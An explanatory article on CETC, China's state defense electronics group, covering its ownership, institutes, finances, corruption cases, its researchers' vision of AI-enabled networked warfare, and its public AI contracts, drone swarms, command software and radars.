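# CETC: China's State Defense Electronics Group and Military AI

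## What CETC is and how its research academy fits in

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (中国电子科技集团, CETC) is a state defense electronics group based in Beijing. It makes much of the radar, communications equipment and command software used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and also runs a large civilian business. One of its academies, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (中国电子科学研究院, CAEIT), develops military systems and publishes studies of how artificial intelligence will change war.

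### Formation, ownership and size

The Chinese government formed CETC in March 2002 out of electronics institutes from the Ministry of Information Industry. *A Model Company* (Luce, 2012), a profile for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces many of the institutes to the defense build-up of the late 1950s and 1960s. These institutes supplied the electronics for the program that gave China its first nuclear bomb, guided missile and satellite. After 2002, most continued their existing lines of research under CETC.

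The central government owns all of CETC and exercises that ownership through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that oversees the companies under Beijing's direct control. SASAC appoints members of CETC's board, including the outside directors Liu Caiming and Zhang Suxin in October 2026, according to *国务院国资委：6户中央企业外部董事职务变动* (2026), a bulletin from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). SASAC's Communist Party chief since June 30, 2026, Cheng Fubo, comes from the arms industry. Caixin's *China Names Aerospace Veteran Party Chief of State-Assets Regulator* (2026) reported that the party moved him there from the chairmanship of the aircraft maker AVIC. The PLA is CETC's customer and has no ownership stake in it.

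The best figures for CETC's size come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks the world's arms companies each year. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian et al., 2025) puts CETC's 2024 revenue at $55.2 billion, of which $18.9 billion came from arms. CETC ranked ninth in the world by arms revenue and second in China, after AVIC. It accounted for more than a fifth of the combined arms revenue of the eight Chinese companies in the ranking.

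Arms sales made up 34 per cent of CETC's revenue, the highest share among the seven Chinese groups for which SIPRI could calculate one. The share was 25 per cent at AVIC and 23 per cent at the land-weapons maker NORINCO. CETC's figure probably understates how much of its business serves the military. SIPRI counts only goods and services designed specifically for military purposes and sold to military customers, so it may exclude a general-purpose component used in a PLA radar. SIPRI marks its numbers for AVIC and several other Chinese groups as highly uncertain estimates, but not its numbers for CETC.

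Staff numbers are less certain. Luce put them at 80,000 in 2012. A figure of about 150,000 now circulates, usually without a date. It probably comes from around 2018, before CETC absorbed Potevio, a state maker of telecommunications equipment, in 2021, so the current number may well be higher.

### Institutes, subsidiaries and listed companies

Most of CETC's research takes place in numbered institutes, each with its own specialty. Luce counted 55 of them in 2012, along with 184 commercial subsidiaries, most of which the institutes had set up themselves over the preceding two decades. Four institutes matter most for military AI:

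- The 14th, in Nanjing, develops radar.
- The 28th, also in Nanjing, develops command systems and also goes by the name Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering.
- The 30th works on network security and is the parent of Westone, a well-known Chinese information-security company.
- The 54th works on communications and on the control of drones.

Double names of this kind are common in the group. The 15th institute calls itself the North China Research Institute of Computing Technology, and the 29th has used the name Siwi Electronics Corporation. Some subsidiaries have also kept quiet about their parent organizations. Luce found that neither the 32nd institute nor the software company Venus acknowledged the other on its website, although the institute had founded Venus and once held most of its shares. Luce thought these habits helped CETC avoid notice abroad. Some of the names may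 have a more ordinary explanation, since the institutes are older than the group, but either way a contract, a research paper or an export license may involve CETC without naming it.

Luce writes that the institutes also "appear to operate more or less autonomously", so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. For example, a command system from the 28th does not show that the 54th's drone software works.

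CETC Blue Sky (电科蓝天), which makes power systems for spacecraft and other uses, is an example of a listed company that grew out of a CETC institute. 电科蓝天's *2025 环境、社会和公司治理 (ESG) 报告* (2026), its environmental, social and governance report, traces the company to October 1992, when CETC's 18th institute funded a state enterprise in Tianjin. CETC approved its conversion into a limited company in 2014, and by 2017 it was a wholly owned unit directly under the group's headquarters. It went through a "mixed-ownership" reform, which brings other investors into a state company, from January 2021 to May 2022. Its shares began trading on February 10, 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The company says its products range from defense to civilian use. It has three product lines: space power, new energy and "special" power supplies, a word Chinese manufacturers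 commonly use for military goods.

Blue Sky remained tied to the laboratories after its listing. Its chair, Zheng Hongyu, is also the Communist Party secretary of the 18th institute and, since September 2025, of the 13th, according to the candidates' biographies in 电科蓝天's *关于董事会换届选举的公告* (2026), a filing on the election of a new board. Zheng joined the 13th institute in 1990, rose to deputy director, spent three years in departments at CETC headquarters and then went to run Blue Sky. Private investors can buy shares in the company, but its chair answers to the same state group as the institute that created it.

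### Serving the PLA and selling to civilians

The policy behind this arrangement is military-civil fusion, China's effort to join civilian and defense technology, firms and research so that each side benefits from the other. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, but the idea is older. Luce's article treats CETC as a model of its earlier form, "civil-military integration". Officials believed that a strong military could come only from a vigorous, technologically advanced civilian economy.

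In practice, the state pays a CETC institute for research in, say, semiconductors or antennas. The institute sells military products to the PLA and sets up a subsidiary to sell related products on the open market, and the profits help pay for more research. In 2012 CETC also had 15 state key laboratories, which bring in further grants, and many of its institutes trained graduate students. In a 2006 plan, the government asked the defense groups to spend at least 3 per cent of revenue on research and development. CETC was the only group to promise more, at least 5 per cent.

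CETC's civilian work ranges from lasers to washing machines and power plants, according to Luce, and CETC is the largest shareholder of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. Civilian business has also given the institutes foreign partners. The 54th won the contract to supply antennas for ASKAP, a large radio telescope in Australia. Through a subsidiary, it also had a joint venture with the American defense contractor Harris. The venture made military-grade field switches and mobile radio systems for sale in China and Russia. Harris is now part of L3Harris, which was one place below CETC in SIPRI's ranking for 2024. The subsidiary CETC International is an official arms exporter and had branches in 13 countries in 2012.

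Luce also suggested that CETC acts as a middleman for private companies doing business with the PLA. The 15th institute had advertised itself on a recruitment site as the commercial representative to the military for Huawei and the American company Emerson Electric. This is thin evidence, because a job advertisement shows what the institute wanted applicants to believe and doesn't establish how much trade the institute handled. Luce's account is also almost fifteen years old, and the foreign partnerships it describes date from a time when American companies could work with CETC's institutes far more freely than they can now.

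### CAEIT and its two roles

CAEIT is the part of CETC mentioned most often in discussions of AI and war. The numbered institutes tend to specialize in one kind of equipment, while CAEIT works on how radars, data links, aircraft and command posts should fit together as a system. It is best known for its work on early-warning aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft from the air. Wang Xiaomo, the engineer whom Chinese media call the father of China's early-warning aircraft, was CAEIT's executive vice-president. The academy has also worked on drone swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another so that no operator has to steer each one.

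CAEIT's researchers also write studies of future war and foreign military technology, and the academy publishes a Chinese-language technical journal whose English title is *Journal of China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*. Authors from other CETC institutes, universities and military bodies contribute to the journal, so an article in it may not be by CAEIT staff and doesn't necessarily state CETC policy.

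CETC has a development strategy research center, separate from CAEIT, that also publishes on military AI. The two bodies share a parent and many interests, so English-language accounts can easily confuse them. Neither writes PLA doctrine. The strategy center's staff advise on the group's direction, while CAEIT also designs equipment. That work gives CAEIT's researchers a close view of what is technically possible, but also a commercial interest in their conclusions, since a military that accepts their picture of future war will need more of the networks and command systems that CETC sells.

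CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), is a civilian academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, known for its reports on telecommunications and the AI industry. Its initials also cause confusion, but it is not part of CETC.

CAEIT's publications repeatedly use two PLA terms, informatized warfare and intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). Informatized warfare is war decided by networks, sensors and the control of information. Intelligentized warfare is the stage that Chinese strategists expect next, in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. China's 2019 defense white paper described war as moving toward the informatized form, with the intelligentized form on the horizon. In an informatized air defense force, for example, a radar detects an aircraft and passes the track over a network to a command post, where officers decide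 which missile battery should fire. In an intelligentized force, software would sort many such tracks at once, identify the threats and match each one to a battery, and the officers would approve the result or, in some versions, only supervise. The PLA does not treat the first stage as finished, and an intelligentized force would still depend on the radars and data links of the informatized one, both of which CETC makes.

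### Leadership changes and corruption cases

China's leaders have been removing senior people from the defense industry since 2023, and CETC has been affected. On December 24, 2025, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, expelled four defense executives. One was Fan Youshan, who had been vice chairman of NORINCO for five years before moving to CETC, according to NTD's *China Expels 4 Defense Executives as Anti-Corruption Purge Continues* (2025). (NTD is a New York broadcaster strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, though the advisory body announced the expulsions on its own website.) The body gave no reasons. Its rules allow it to dismiss members under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law.

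In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed a more prominent figure, former CETC general manager Wu Manqing, from its list of members, along with two other defense scientists (Caixin, *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy*, 2026). Wu had also been a vice president of the engineering academy. *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026), connects him with radar and electronic information systems, the core of CETC's military work. His removal is a strong sign of political trouble, but it is not a conviction, and no public charge accompanied it.

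It is uncertain whether any of this has delayed CETC's work. Its arms revenue fell by 10 per cent in 2024, from $21.1 billion to $18.9 billion after adjusting for inflation, but that was before Fan and Wu lost their positions. Scarazzato and colleagues found that arms revenue dropped at six of the eight Chinese companies in that year's ranking, amid corruption allegations that delayed new purchases and led to reviews of existing contracts. They link the drops at NORINCO and the missile maker CASC to the removal of particular executives, but give no specific explanation for CETC's. The general slowdown is therefore the most likely cause, and a CETC scandal is only a possibility. Lopes da Silva (2026), in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*, reports that arms revenue rose by 7.0 per cent the following year for companies in Asia and Oceania, including Japanese,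 South Korean and Indian firms.

CETC remains in favor as an institution. In July 2026 Xi Jinping presented China's highest science award to Ben De, a radar engineer at CETC's 14th institute. 中国电子报 (2026), an industry newspaper, put the ceremony on its front page.

### Where observers disagree

Analysts disagree about how much military AI CETC delivers. The group won more published military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 than any other Chinese state company, and some take this as a sign that it is central to the PLA's plans. Others point out that a contract notice records an order, which may not lead to a system that soldiers use.

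It is also disputed whether outside restrictions slow CETC down. The United States has limited exports to many of its institutes, reasoning that Chinese military electronics still need foreign chips, tools and software. Skeptics doubt that these limits can hold against a group that has dozens of semi-independent laboratories and well over a hundred companies, and that often uses more than one name.

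## How CETC's researchers expect AI to change war

CETC's researchers expect the side with the better network to win future wars. In their view, AI will matter most in the connections between forces, where it can combine data from many sensors, choose which weapon should respond and reroute messages around damage. A better missile still helps, but only if the network can direct it to a target. Papers from CAEIT and other CETC institutes set out this position in 2024 and 2026 and advised on what China should build.

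### The network information system-of-systems

The authors call this network 网络信息体系, the network information system-of-systems. A radar and a missile battery are separate systems, but they become a system-of-systems once data links, command posts and shared software let them operate as one in combat.

The idea predates the current AI boom. In 2019 Wu Manqing, the CETC general manager whom the Chinese Academy of Engineering later removed from its member list, described a future in which digital networks would join the physical, informational and cognitive domains. The journal *科技导报* (2019) printed his remarks alongside those of Lu Jun, a designer of early-warning aircraft, who said that no single discipline could solve the problem of a network information system and that engineers had to treat it as a whole.

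Suppose a force has five sensors, three command posts and four missile batteries. If each battery depends on one sensor and one post, there are four routes from detection to strike, and an enemy who destroys a battery's sensor also disables the battery. If any sensor can work with any post and any battery, the force has 60 routes without buying any new weapons, and losing one sensor leaves 48. But someone then has to choose among dozens of routes for each target, within minutes and while the enemy is jamming some of them. Staff officers can't do that by hand for a hundred targets, so they would need AI to help them choose.

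*Concept of Future Intelligent Kill Web*, a Chinese paper, makes a similar argument about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to its abstract, a single weapon system and its kill chain can hardly cope with fast, intense war between great powers. The paper instead proposes a "kill web" that can regroup its own parts and keep working under attack.

### What the authors want China to build

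Three CAEIT researchers, Ma Zhiqiang, Qian Hongbao and Wang Jipeng, made the broadest version of the argument in *Development Vision for Future Intelligent Network Information System* (2024). They begin with the aim of winning an "intelligent advantage" in future war. In the abstract, they write that the explosive growth of AI is changing the technology of combat, so China needs an intelligent version of its military network. They promise a blueprint covering the network's concept, capabilities and architecture.

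Their recommendations are mostly about organization. They want deeper "top-level design", earlier investment in forward-looking work and new ways of running development. Top-level design is Chinese planning language for fixing the overall structure centrally before anyone builds the parts. The advice follows from their argument, since equipment that each service buys separately may never connect. Following it would also bring work to CAEIT, which specializes in fitting the parts together. The article is seven pages long and has six references, so it is closer to a position paper than to research.

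Zuo Yi, Yang Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Development of Networking Information System of Systems*, published their version in the same CAEIT journal, though none of them works at CAEIT. Zuo is at the 28th institute, which makes command systems. The others are at CETC's planning institute, and at least some of them also belong to its development strategy research center. Their abstract names three features of the war they expect:

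- Battlefields lose their clear boundaries, so a ship may need data from a satellite or a cyber unit that its own service doesn't control.
- Unmanned forces take over more of the fighting, and they need links and instructions.
- Each side fights the other's whole system, which makes the network itself a target.

Zuo and colleagues draw two main recommendations from this. One is to develop "system intelligence", which appears to mean intelligence in the network as a whole as well as in individual machines. The other is to create a "digital space" as a new field for the network to expand into. The abstract does not define "digital space". It may mean digital models of the battlefield on which software could train and staffs could rehearse, or something broader.

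*The Preliminary Study on Intelligence Development of Airborne ISR Equipment* (Shen Yanfeng and Zhen Junyi, 2024) discusses aircraft used for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Zhen works at CAEIT and Shen at Lingyun, a technology company in Wuhan. The abstract limits the discussion to technology that designers could use soon and identifies three main needs: better detection, management of radio frequencies and interaction between people and machines. All three needs arise on a crowded aircraft, where a few operators face thousands of radar returns and the radar, radios and any jammers can interfere with one another.

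Shen and Zhen recommend dividing up research better, running demonstration projects and strengthening the "genetic idea", which probably means designing AI into an aircraft from the start. Their call for demonstrations suggests that in 2024 they thought much of this was still unproven.

These three CETC-linked abstracts describe what their authors want and why, but none reports a measurement or any other evidence that an intelligent network works.

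### Keeping the radio links open

Li Fukai, a senior engineer at CAEIT and the national laboratory for radio-wave propagation, led the team behind the fourth paper, published in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on April 29, 2026. The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* report, summarizes the team's case for combining AI with the physics of radio waves. The team claims that AI could help the PLA hold a wireless link over 5,000 km without a satellite by predicting the best frequencies hours in advance.

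Such a link normally uses shortwave radio, at roughly 3 to 30 megahertz. The signal travels up to the ionosphere, a region of electrically charged gas that begins about 60 km above the ground, and bends back to Earth far beyond the horizon. The ionosphere returns a signal sent straight up only if its frequency is below about 9√N hertz, where N is the number of free electrons per cubic meter in the ionosphere's densest layer. Signals that arrive at a slant can use higher frequencies, around three times as high on a long path.

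Sunlight creates those electrons, so the limit changes through the day. With a trillion electrons per cubic meter, a fairly typical daytime value, the overhead limit is 9 megahertz and the long-distance limit is about 27. At night the density may fall to a tenth of that, and the long-distance limit drops to between 8 and 9 megahertz. An operator who stays on 15 megahertz after dark may lose the link. Using a very low frequency all the time doesn't work either, because the lowest part of the ionosphere absorbs low frequencies in daylight. Solar flares strengthen that absorption within minutes, and magnetic storms can thin the reflecting layer for days.

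A force with a good forecast could give its ships a timetable of frequencies before they sail. The ships could then change channel before the link faded, and would need fewer test transmissions, which an enemy can detect and locate. This would matter most if the enemy had jammed or destroyed the satellites. A range of 5,000 km from Shanghai extends well past Guam.

Shortwave operators were already communicating across oceans in the 1920s, so the possible advance is in reliability. Shortwave channels can carry voice, text and small files, but they are too narrow for the live radar images and drone video that an all-connecting network would need. Better forecasts would therefore give the PLA a more reliable backup for orders and short target reports, though a sudden solar flare would still be hard to predict hours ahead.

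The Star also reports that in experiments at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, new AI-designed signals cut errors under strong jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If those rates are per bit, 1,000-bit messages would go from an average of ten errors each to one error in every ten messages. The signals also raised the amount of data sent by nearly 300 per cent. In another test, AI-steered antennas improved speeds for users at the edge of a 5G cell by more than 25 per cent. These results are useful for separate parts of a radio system, but they don't test the "self-evolving" network that Li's team imagines, which would learn from its surroundings and reconfigure itself.

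The team says that American early-warning aircraft, carriers, destroyers and frigates already carry devices that monitor radio conditions and routinely collect ionospheric data over important seas. Forecasting software depends on such measurements, so by this account China has to catch up in data collection as well as in algorithms. In related work at the same national laboratory, *Review on research progress of tropospheric duct and applications of artificial intelligence* (Wu Jiajing, Li Qingliang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI to study ducts, layers of air that trap radio waves and can carry a radar's beam past the horizon.

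### From a detected ship to a commander's choice

The example of a ship at sea shows how these pieces would work together. Suppose a long-range coastal radar detects a large vessel and fixes its position to within 20 km. A satellite picks up a radio signal from the same area and places the source to within 5 km. Neither report identifies the type of ship.

The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one picture. Software must determine whether two reports concern the same ship, correct for the time between them and give more weight to the more accurate one. If the two errors, 20 km and 5 km, are independent, the combined error is 20 × 5 ÷ √(20² + 5²), or about 4.9 km. The radar barely improves the position estimate, but its repeated observations show the ship's course and speed. The network then sends a drone to take pictures, and recognition software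 compares them with known ship types and classifies the vessel as a destroyer, with a stated probability.

Time now matters as much as accuracy. A ship moving at 30 knots covers about 28 km in half an hour, so a report on its location that waits half an hour in a queue can be useless, however good the sensor or missile. This is the best practical argument for CETC's position.

Once the target is identified, software checks which aircraft and missile batteries are in range, which links to them still work and how long each would take, then ranks the options. The commander can order a strike, keep watching or ask for another look, and the sensors then report the result.

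CETC's researchers want to use AI in nearly every step before the commander's decision. Shen and Zhen would use it for detection and frequency management, Li's team in the links, and Zuo and colleagues throughout the system. They don't state in their abstracts who must authorize a strike, but Shen and Zhen's attention to human-machine interaction implies that operators would remain.

Other Chinese writing is more explicit. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for CNA, an American research organization, draws on 52 articles from Chinese official and military media. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people altogether because war would become too fast and complex. Some PLA officers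 also want the software to do more than rank options. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, quotes two writers from an air defense brigade who describe a system that assigns strike tasks itself, "autonomously closing the kill chain". With such a system, the commander in the ship example might only set the rules beforehand and intervene if something looked wrong.

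Language models could be used at the same point to summarize the picture and draft options. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, a Chinese study of that use, predicts large gains in intelligence work but warns in its abstract of possible catastrophic consequences. A hurried commander would find it hard to spot an invented detail in a fluent summary.

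### How much authority these papers have

The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and the definitions remain "purposefully vague", according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Readers therefore have no public doctrine to check a CETC paper against.

The network information system-of-systems has official backing. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization and, in the same sentence, for stronger joint operations based on this network. When the PLA created its Information Support Force in April 2024, Xi called the new branch a key support for building and using the network. The term is also used outside CETC. *Joint All-domain Command and Control Technology Based on Networked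 Information System* (Xu, 2024), from the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, bases a joint command scheme on the network. CETC's researchers are therefore working within a policy the leadership has endorsed, but their designs and priorities are their own proposals.

People with less commercial interest in those proposals than CETC make the same argument. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found the same interest in combining information across land, sea, air and space and in better data transmission. Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology called the battlefield information network "the foundation for constructing the kill chain". But the PLA articles also covered drone swarms and logistics at length, so CETC's researchers may prioritize the network partly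 because of where they work.

None of these surveys can show that commanders act on the articles. Bresnick makes no claim about the writers' influence, and notes that even PLA researchers may not know about the latest systems or may lack permission to discuss them. Wang and colleagues warn that academic journals may not reflect what units do. The papers are better evidence of what CETC wants to sell and which problems its engineers take seriously than of what the PLA has decided.

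### Technical doubts among Chinese experts

Chinese specialists have been candid about the problems. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People in the defense industry wrote 16 of these, and PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered an overstatement.

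Several of their doubts apply directly to the ship. Some authors said that conditions at sea interfere with sensors and that it is hard to tell warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Others said that the PLA struggled to combine data from radar, sonar and optical sensors. They also worried about the military links on which CETC's whole argument depends. They feared that these links lacked the capacity for growing volumes of video, and that parts of the force would keep relying on expensive, fragile data links for some time.

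Training data was another weakness. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and the experts feared that exercises were too small and too mild to train software for combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Many of the experts also distrusted the software because it could not explain its recommendations and because an enemy might feed it deceptive inputs or tamper with its data.

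CETC engineers have acknowledged some of these problems. *A Review of the Applications and Development Trends of Electromagnetic Spectrum Space*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, several of them at CETC's 10th institute in Chengdu, lists limited sensing and weak control of frequencies among the difficulties in military use. *Recognition Method of Key Nodes in Command and Control Network*, by Chang, Li and Liu (2025), two of them from the 54th institute, uses a neural network to identify the most important points in a command network. This could help a defender decide what to protect or an attacker decide what to hit. The arithmetic example treated every sensor as equally replaceable, but in a real network the loss of a few points may cause most of the damage.

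Bresnick's articles are now four to six years old, and AI has improved enormously since then. But Wang and colleagues found that Chinese authors in 2024 and 2025 still worried about scarce data, insufficient algorithms, and commanders who understood too little about AI. RAND itself judged that AI suited the early steps, such as finding and classifying targets, while complex tactical decisions still depended on humans. That judgment was about the models of late 2025, so AI may already be able to handle more of those decisions. Better models help less with the other problems, because they can't supply records of a war that China hasn't fought or get a drone's video through a jammed link.

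The two surveys differ on the risk of escalation. Most of the writers Bresnick cites feared that military AI could encourage preemptive strikes or make a crisis harder to control. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, or of AI acting outside human control, in the later PLA literature. Differences between the samples may explain much of this, because Bresnick included university scholars and a foreign affairs journal, while the RAND survey concentrated on publications with PLA ties. Military authors may also have become less willing to discuss such risks in public.

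## What CETC has built for the Chinese military

CETC's researchers have described the network they want the PLA to have. Outside observers disagree about how much of it the group has delivered.

CETC may be the PLA's central supplier of AI. It leads other state companies in public AI contracts, and it makes equipment for most of the steps between detecting a target and giving an order. The PLA already uses CETC's radars and command systems, so the company can add AI through software upgrades without selling new equipment. These upgrades would attract little notice, and the most important would be secret, so the public record would show only a small part of its military AI work.

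The other reading is that the public record contains little proof that CETC has given soldiers AI systems that work in combat. The contracts are mostly small, and several known ones are for simulators and software modules. The drone videos show tests that the maker staged and edited. Companies bring products to air shows to sell them, and research papers may describe tools that nobody has built.

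### The contract record

The best evidence for the first reading comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown University study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). They collected 2,857 public notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included language models and autonomous vehicles, but also virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing. If a winner named a parent organization on its website, they credited the contract to the parent.

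By this count CETC won 90 contracts, or 3.2 per cent of the notices, slightly fewer than the 92 won by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates. The share is small partly because the PLA spread its awards among 1,560 organizations, which won fewer than two each on average. Among state companies, CETC won more than a fifth of the contracts. These companies won $242.9 million at an average of $747,340, which implies about 325 contracts with a published value, or roughly 410 including the 21 per cent without one. Nontraditional vendors, the suppliers that don't report state ownership, won 764 contracts, though their average award was less than a quarter of the state companies'.

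The 54th institute won seven of CETC's contracts, including one for a simulator for controlling a medium-range drone and one for a module that processes and fuses data. The 28th institute, in Nanjing, won five. McFaul and colleagues report that one of these, for shared modules in a big-data application, was worth $1.5 million, and another, for a system to gather and use big data, was worth $5.1 million. The larger award is almost seven times the average for state companies.

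These projects fit the plans in CETC's papers, in which data fusion connects sensors to the commander. But none of the four titles identifies a finished system that a combat unit uses. A simulator is for training or testing, and a module is only part of a larger product.

The study doesn't give a total value for CETC's contracts. If all 90 were worth the average for state companies, they would total about $67 million, less than 0.2 per cent of CETC's arms revenue over the same two years. Either AI is a tiny part of CETC's military business or the military pays for most of it in other ways, for example within the price of a radar or a command post. The second explanation is more likely, because all the notices with published values add up to only $535.5 million, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

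The largest gap in the data is classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents, and they warn that their notices may not represent the PLA's AI purchases as a whole. CETC probably does more secret work than a university or a small software company, so 3.2 per cent probably understates its role. But the aircraft and missile makers do secret work too, so CETC's lead over them might grow or disappear in a full count. The count of 90 may also be too low because some CETC subsidiaries have not acknowledged their parent, and the study would have missed the link.

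No contract value is given in 767 notices, or 27 per cent, so the averages are too low if values are missing more often for expensive projects. CETC won 90 of its 155 recorded bids, or 58 per cent, slightly below the 63 per cent for state companies as a group. Its true rate may be lower, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids and so excludes any CETC bid that ranked fourth or lower.

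McFaul and colleagues also point out that a company that completes a public contract may gain access to unpublished work, including orders with no competing bidders. A $1.5 million software project could therefore lead to a much larger program, but it could also be a trial that led to no further work, and the award notice would look the same in either case.

### CETC's drone swarms

CETC's most famous demonstrations are of drone swarms. In June 2017 the group flew nearly 120 small fixed-wing drones together, a record at the time, and CAEIT flew 200 four months later. The American defense news site TWZ recounts both flights in *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*, which also describes a test that CAEIT reportedly carried out in September 2020.

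The 2020 system looked much more like a weapon. CAEIT mounted 48 launch tubes on a six-wheeled military truck and filled them with loitering munitions, drones that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. It also launched a drone from a tube on a helicopter and dropped another, still in its tube, from a second helicopter. The video shows an operator directing the drones on a tablet-like touch screen while their cameras zoom in on mock targets.

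The number of drones in a swarm is a poor measure of its intelligence. A computer can plan thousands of flight paths in advance for a light show, but a combat swarm has to adapt. Suppose ten drones are searching 100 square kilometers, 10 each, and the enemy shoots down two. The other eight must notice the loss and divide the area again so that each covers 12.5, possibly while the enemy jams the radio links between them.

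TWZ saw at most 11 drones flying in formation in the 2020 video, far fewer than the truck's 48 tubes, and mentioned no jamming or simulated losses. The site thought the launcher looked very mature but said it was unclear whether the PLA had a swarm ready for operations. The tests show that CETC moved from experimental flights to a plausible weapon in about three years, but they don't show that the PLA bought it.

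### Who makes the newer swarms

Other Chinese companies have since shown their own swarms, which are easy to mistake for CETC's. An early example is a truck with 18 launch tubes, made by China Ordnance Equipment Group, another state company, and shown at the 2022 air show in Zhuhai, in southern China. TWZ's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China’s Big Arms Expo* (2022) compared it with CAEIT's truck.

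Reports on the 2024 and 2026 shows attribute several more systems to CETC's competitors:

- Hongshan, software for managing swarms, comes from a subsidiary of the missile maker CASC. According to Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, the 2024 version focused on coordinated drone flights. The 2026 version can connect drones with unmanned ground vehicles and boats, and also covers defense against enemy drones.
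- A swarm made up of different kinds of drones comes from China Electronics (中国电子), according to PLA Daily's *“一展三区”全景展示 空天海陆全域联动* (2026). This company is separate from CETC, although its short Chinese name differs from CETC's (中国电科) by only one character.
- The missile maker CASIC has a family of reconnaissance and attack drones that can operate alone or as a group, as Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported in *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展* (2026).
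- NORINCO makes four-legged "robot wolves" that work in teams of three. They appear in China Youth Daily's *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026). The same article describes an "unmanned autonomous platoon" in which a dozen or so people control more than a hundred machines, but doesn't name its maker.

CETC's own entry in 2026 was Huben (虎贲), a system from the 28th institute. It links an unmanned combat vehicle with drones, robot dogs and humanoid robots, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏“智造”闪耀蓝天* (2026), a report on exhibitors from Jiangsu province. Huben is closer to a mixed team of robots than to the 2017 flights, in which large numbers of similar drones flew together.

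CETC may have displayed other swarms. Before the 2026 show, the organizers said CETC would bring 550 products, including 73 military items it had never exhibited, according to Yicai. News reports describe only a few of them. CETC could also supply radios or software for another company's swarm without public credit.

None of these accounts names a PLA unit that operates Huben or CAEIT's truck launcher, so there is no good public evidence that either is in service. The evidence is much stronger for the Attack-12, a stealth drone that flies alongside crewed aircraft. It appeared in the September 2025 military parade, and in 2026 the air force exhibited it among its own aircraft and explained its missions, China Youth Daily reports. A company can exhibit a product that nobody has ordered, but an armed service has probably adopted a weapon it presents as its own.

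### Command software and radar

CETC's newest command system is Zhishu (智枢). The 28th institute first presented it as a complete product at the Zhuhai show that opened on December 7, 2026. It combines information from many sources and answers officers' questions. Yan Deheng, a senior engineer at the institute, told Xinhua Daily that it works as an "intelligent staff officer". For instance, a commander preparing to move a battalion might ask which bridges on the route can carry its tanks, and the software would search the reports that a human assistant would otherwise have to read.

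CETC's other work makes the system plausible. When McFaul and colleagues examined its catalog, CETC was already advertising command products for the army, navy and air force, as well as a joint command product, and the 28th institute's two big-data contracts cover related work. But Yan was promoting his institute's product, and the article includes no test results and mentions no PLA customer.

The same article gives more detail about one of the institute's civilian products, a system that manages low-altitude air traffic across a province. It can reportedly support 100,000 users and calculate 500,000 flight tracks in real time, and is already running in Jiangsu, Shandong and Fujian. This is better evidence that the institute has delivered the product, because the article names provinces where people could check. It also suggests the institute can build large systems that track many aircraft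 at once, though a civilian network doesn't have to survive jamming or missile attack.

CETC also has competition in command software. Science and Technology Daily reports that CASIC brought its own coastal defense command shelter to Zhuhai, with software for planning operations and running simulations.

The 14th institute showed two radars for the first time, the YLC-34 and the SLC-20. The SLC-20 is designed to detect small drones that fly low and slowly, which are hard to tell from birds. In both radars, a neural network extracts "micro-Doppler" features, the small frequency changes that moving parts such as rotor blades produce, and a large AI model then classifies the target.

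An object moving toward a radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. The SLC-20 works in the X band, where a typical wavelength is 3 cm, so a drone and a bird approaching at 15 meters per second both shift the echo by the same amount, 1,000 hertz. But if the tips of the drone's rotor blades move at 100 meters per second, they spread the echo by up to about 6,700 hertz on either side. A bird's wings, beating at perhaps 5 meters per second, spread it by only about 330 hertz. The neural network learns to recognize such patterns as they change over time.

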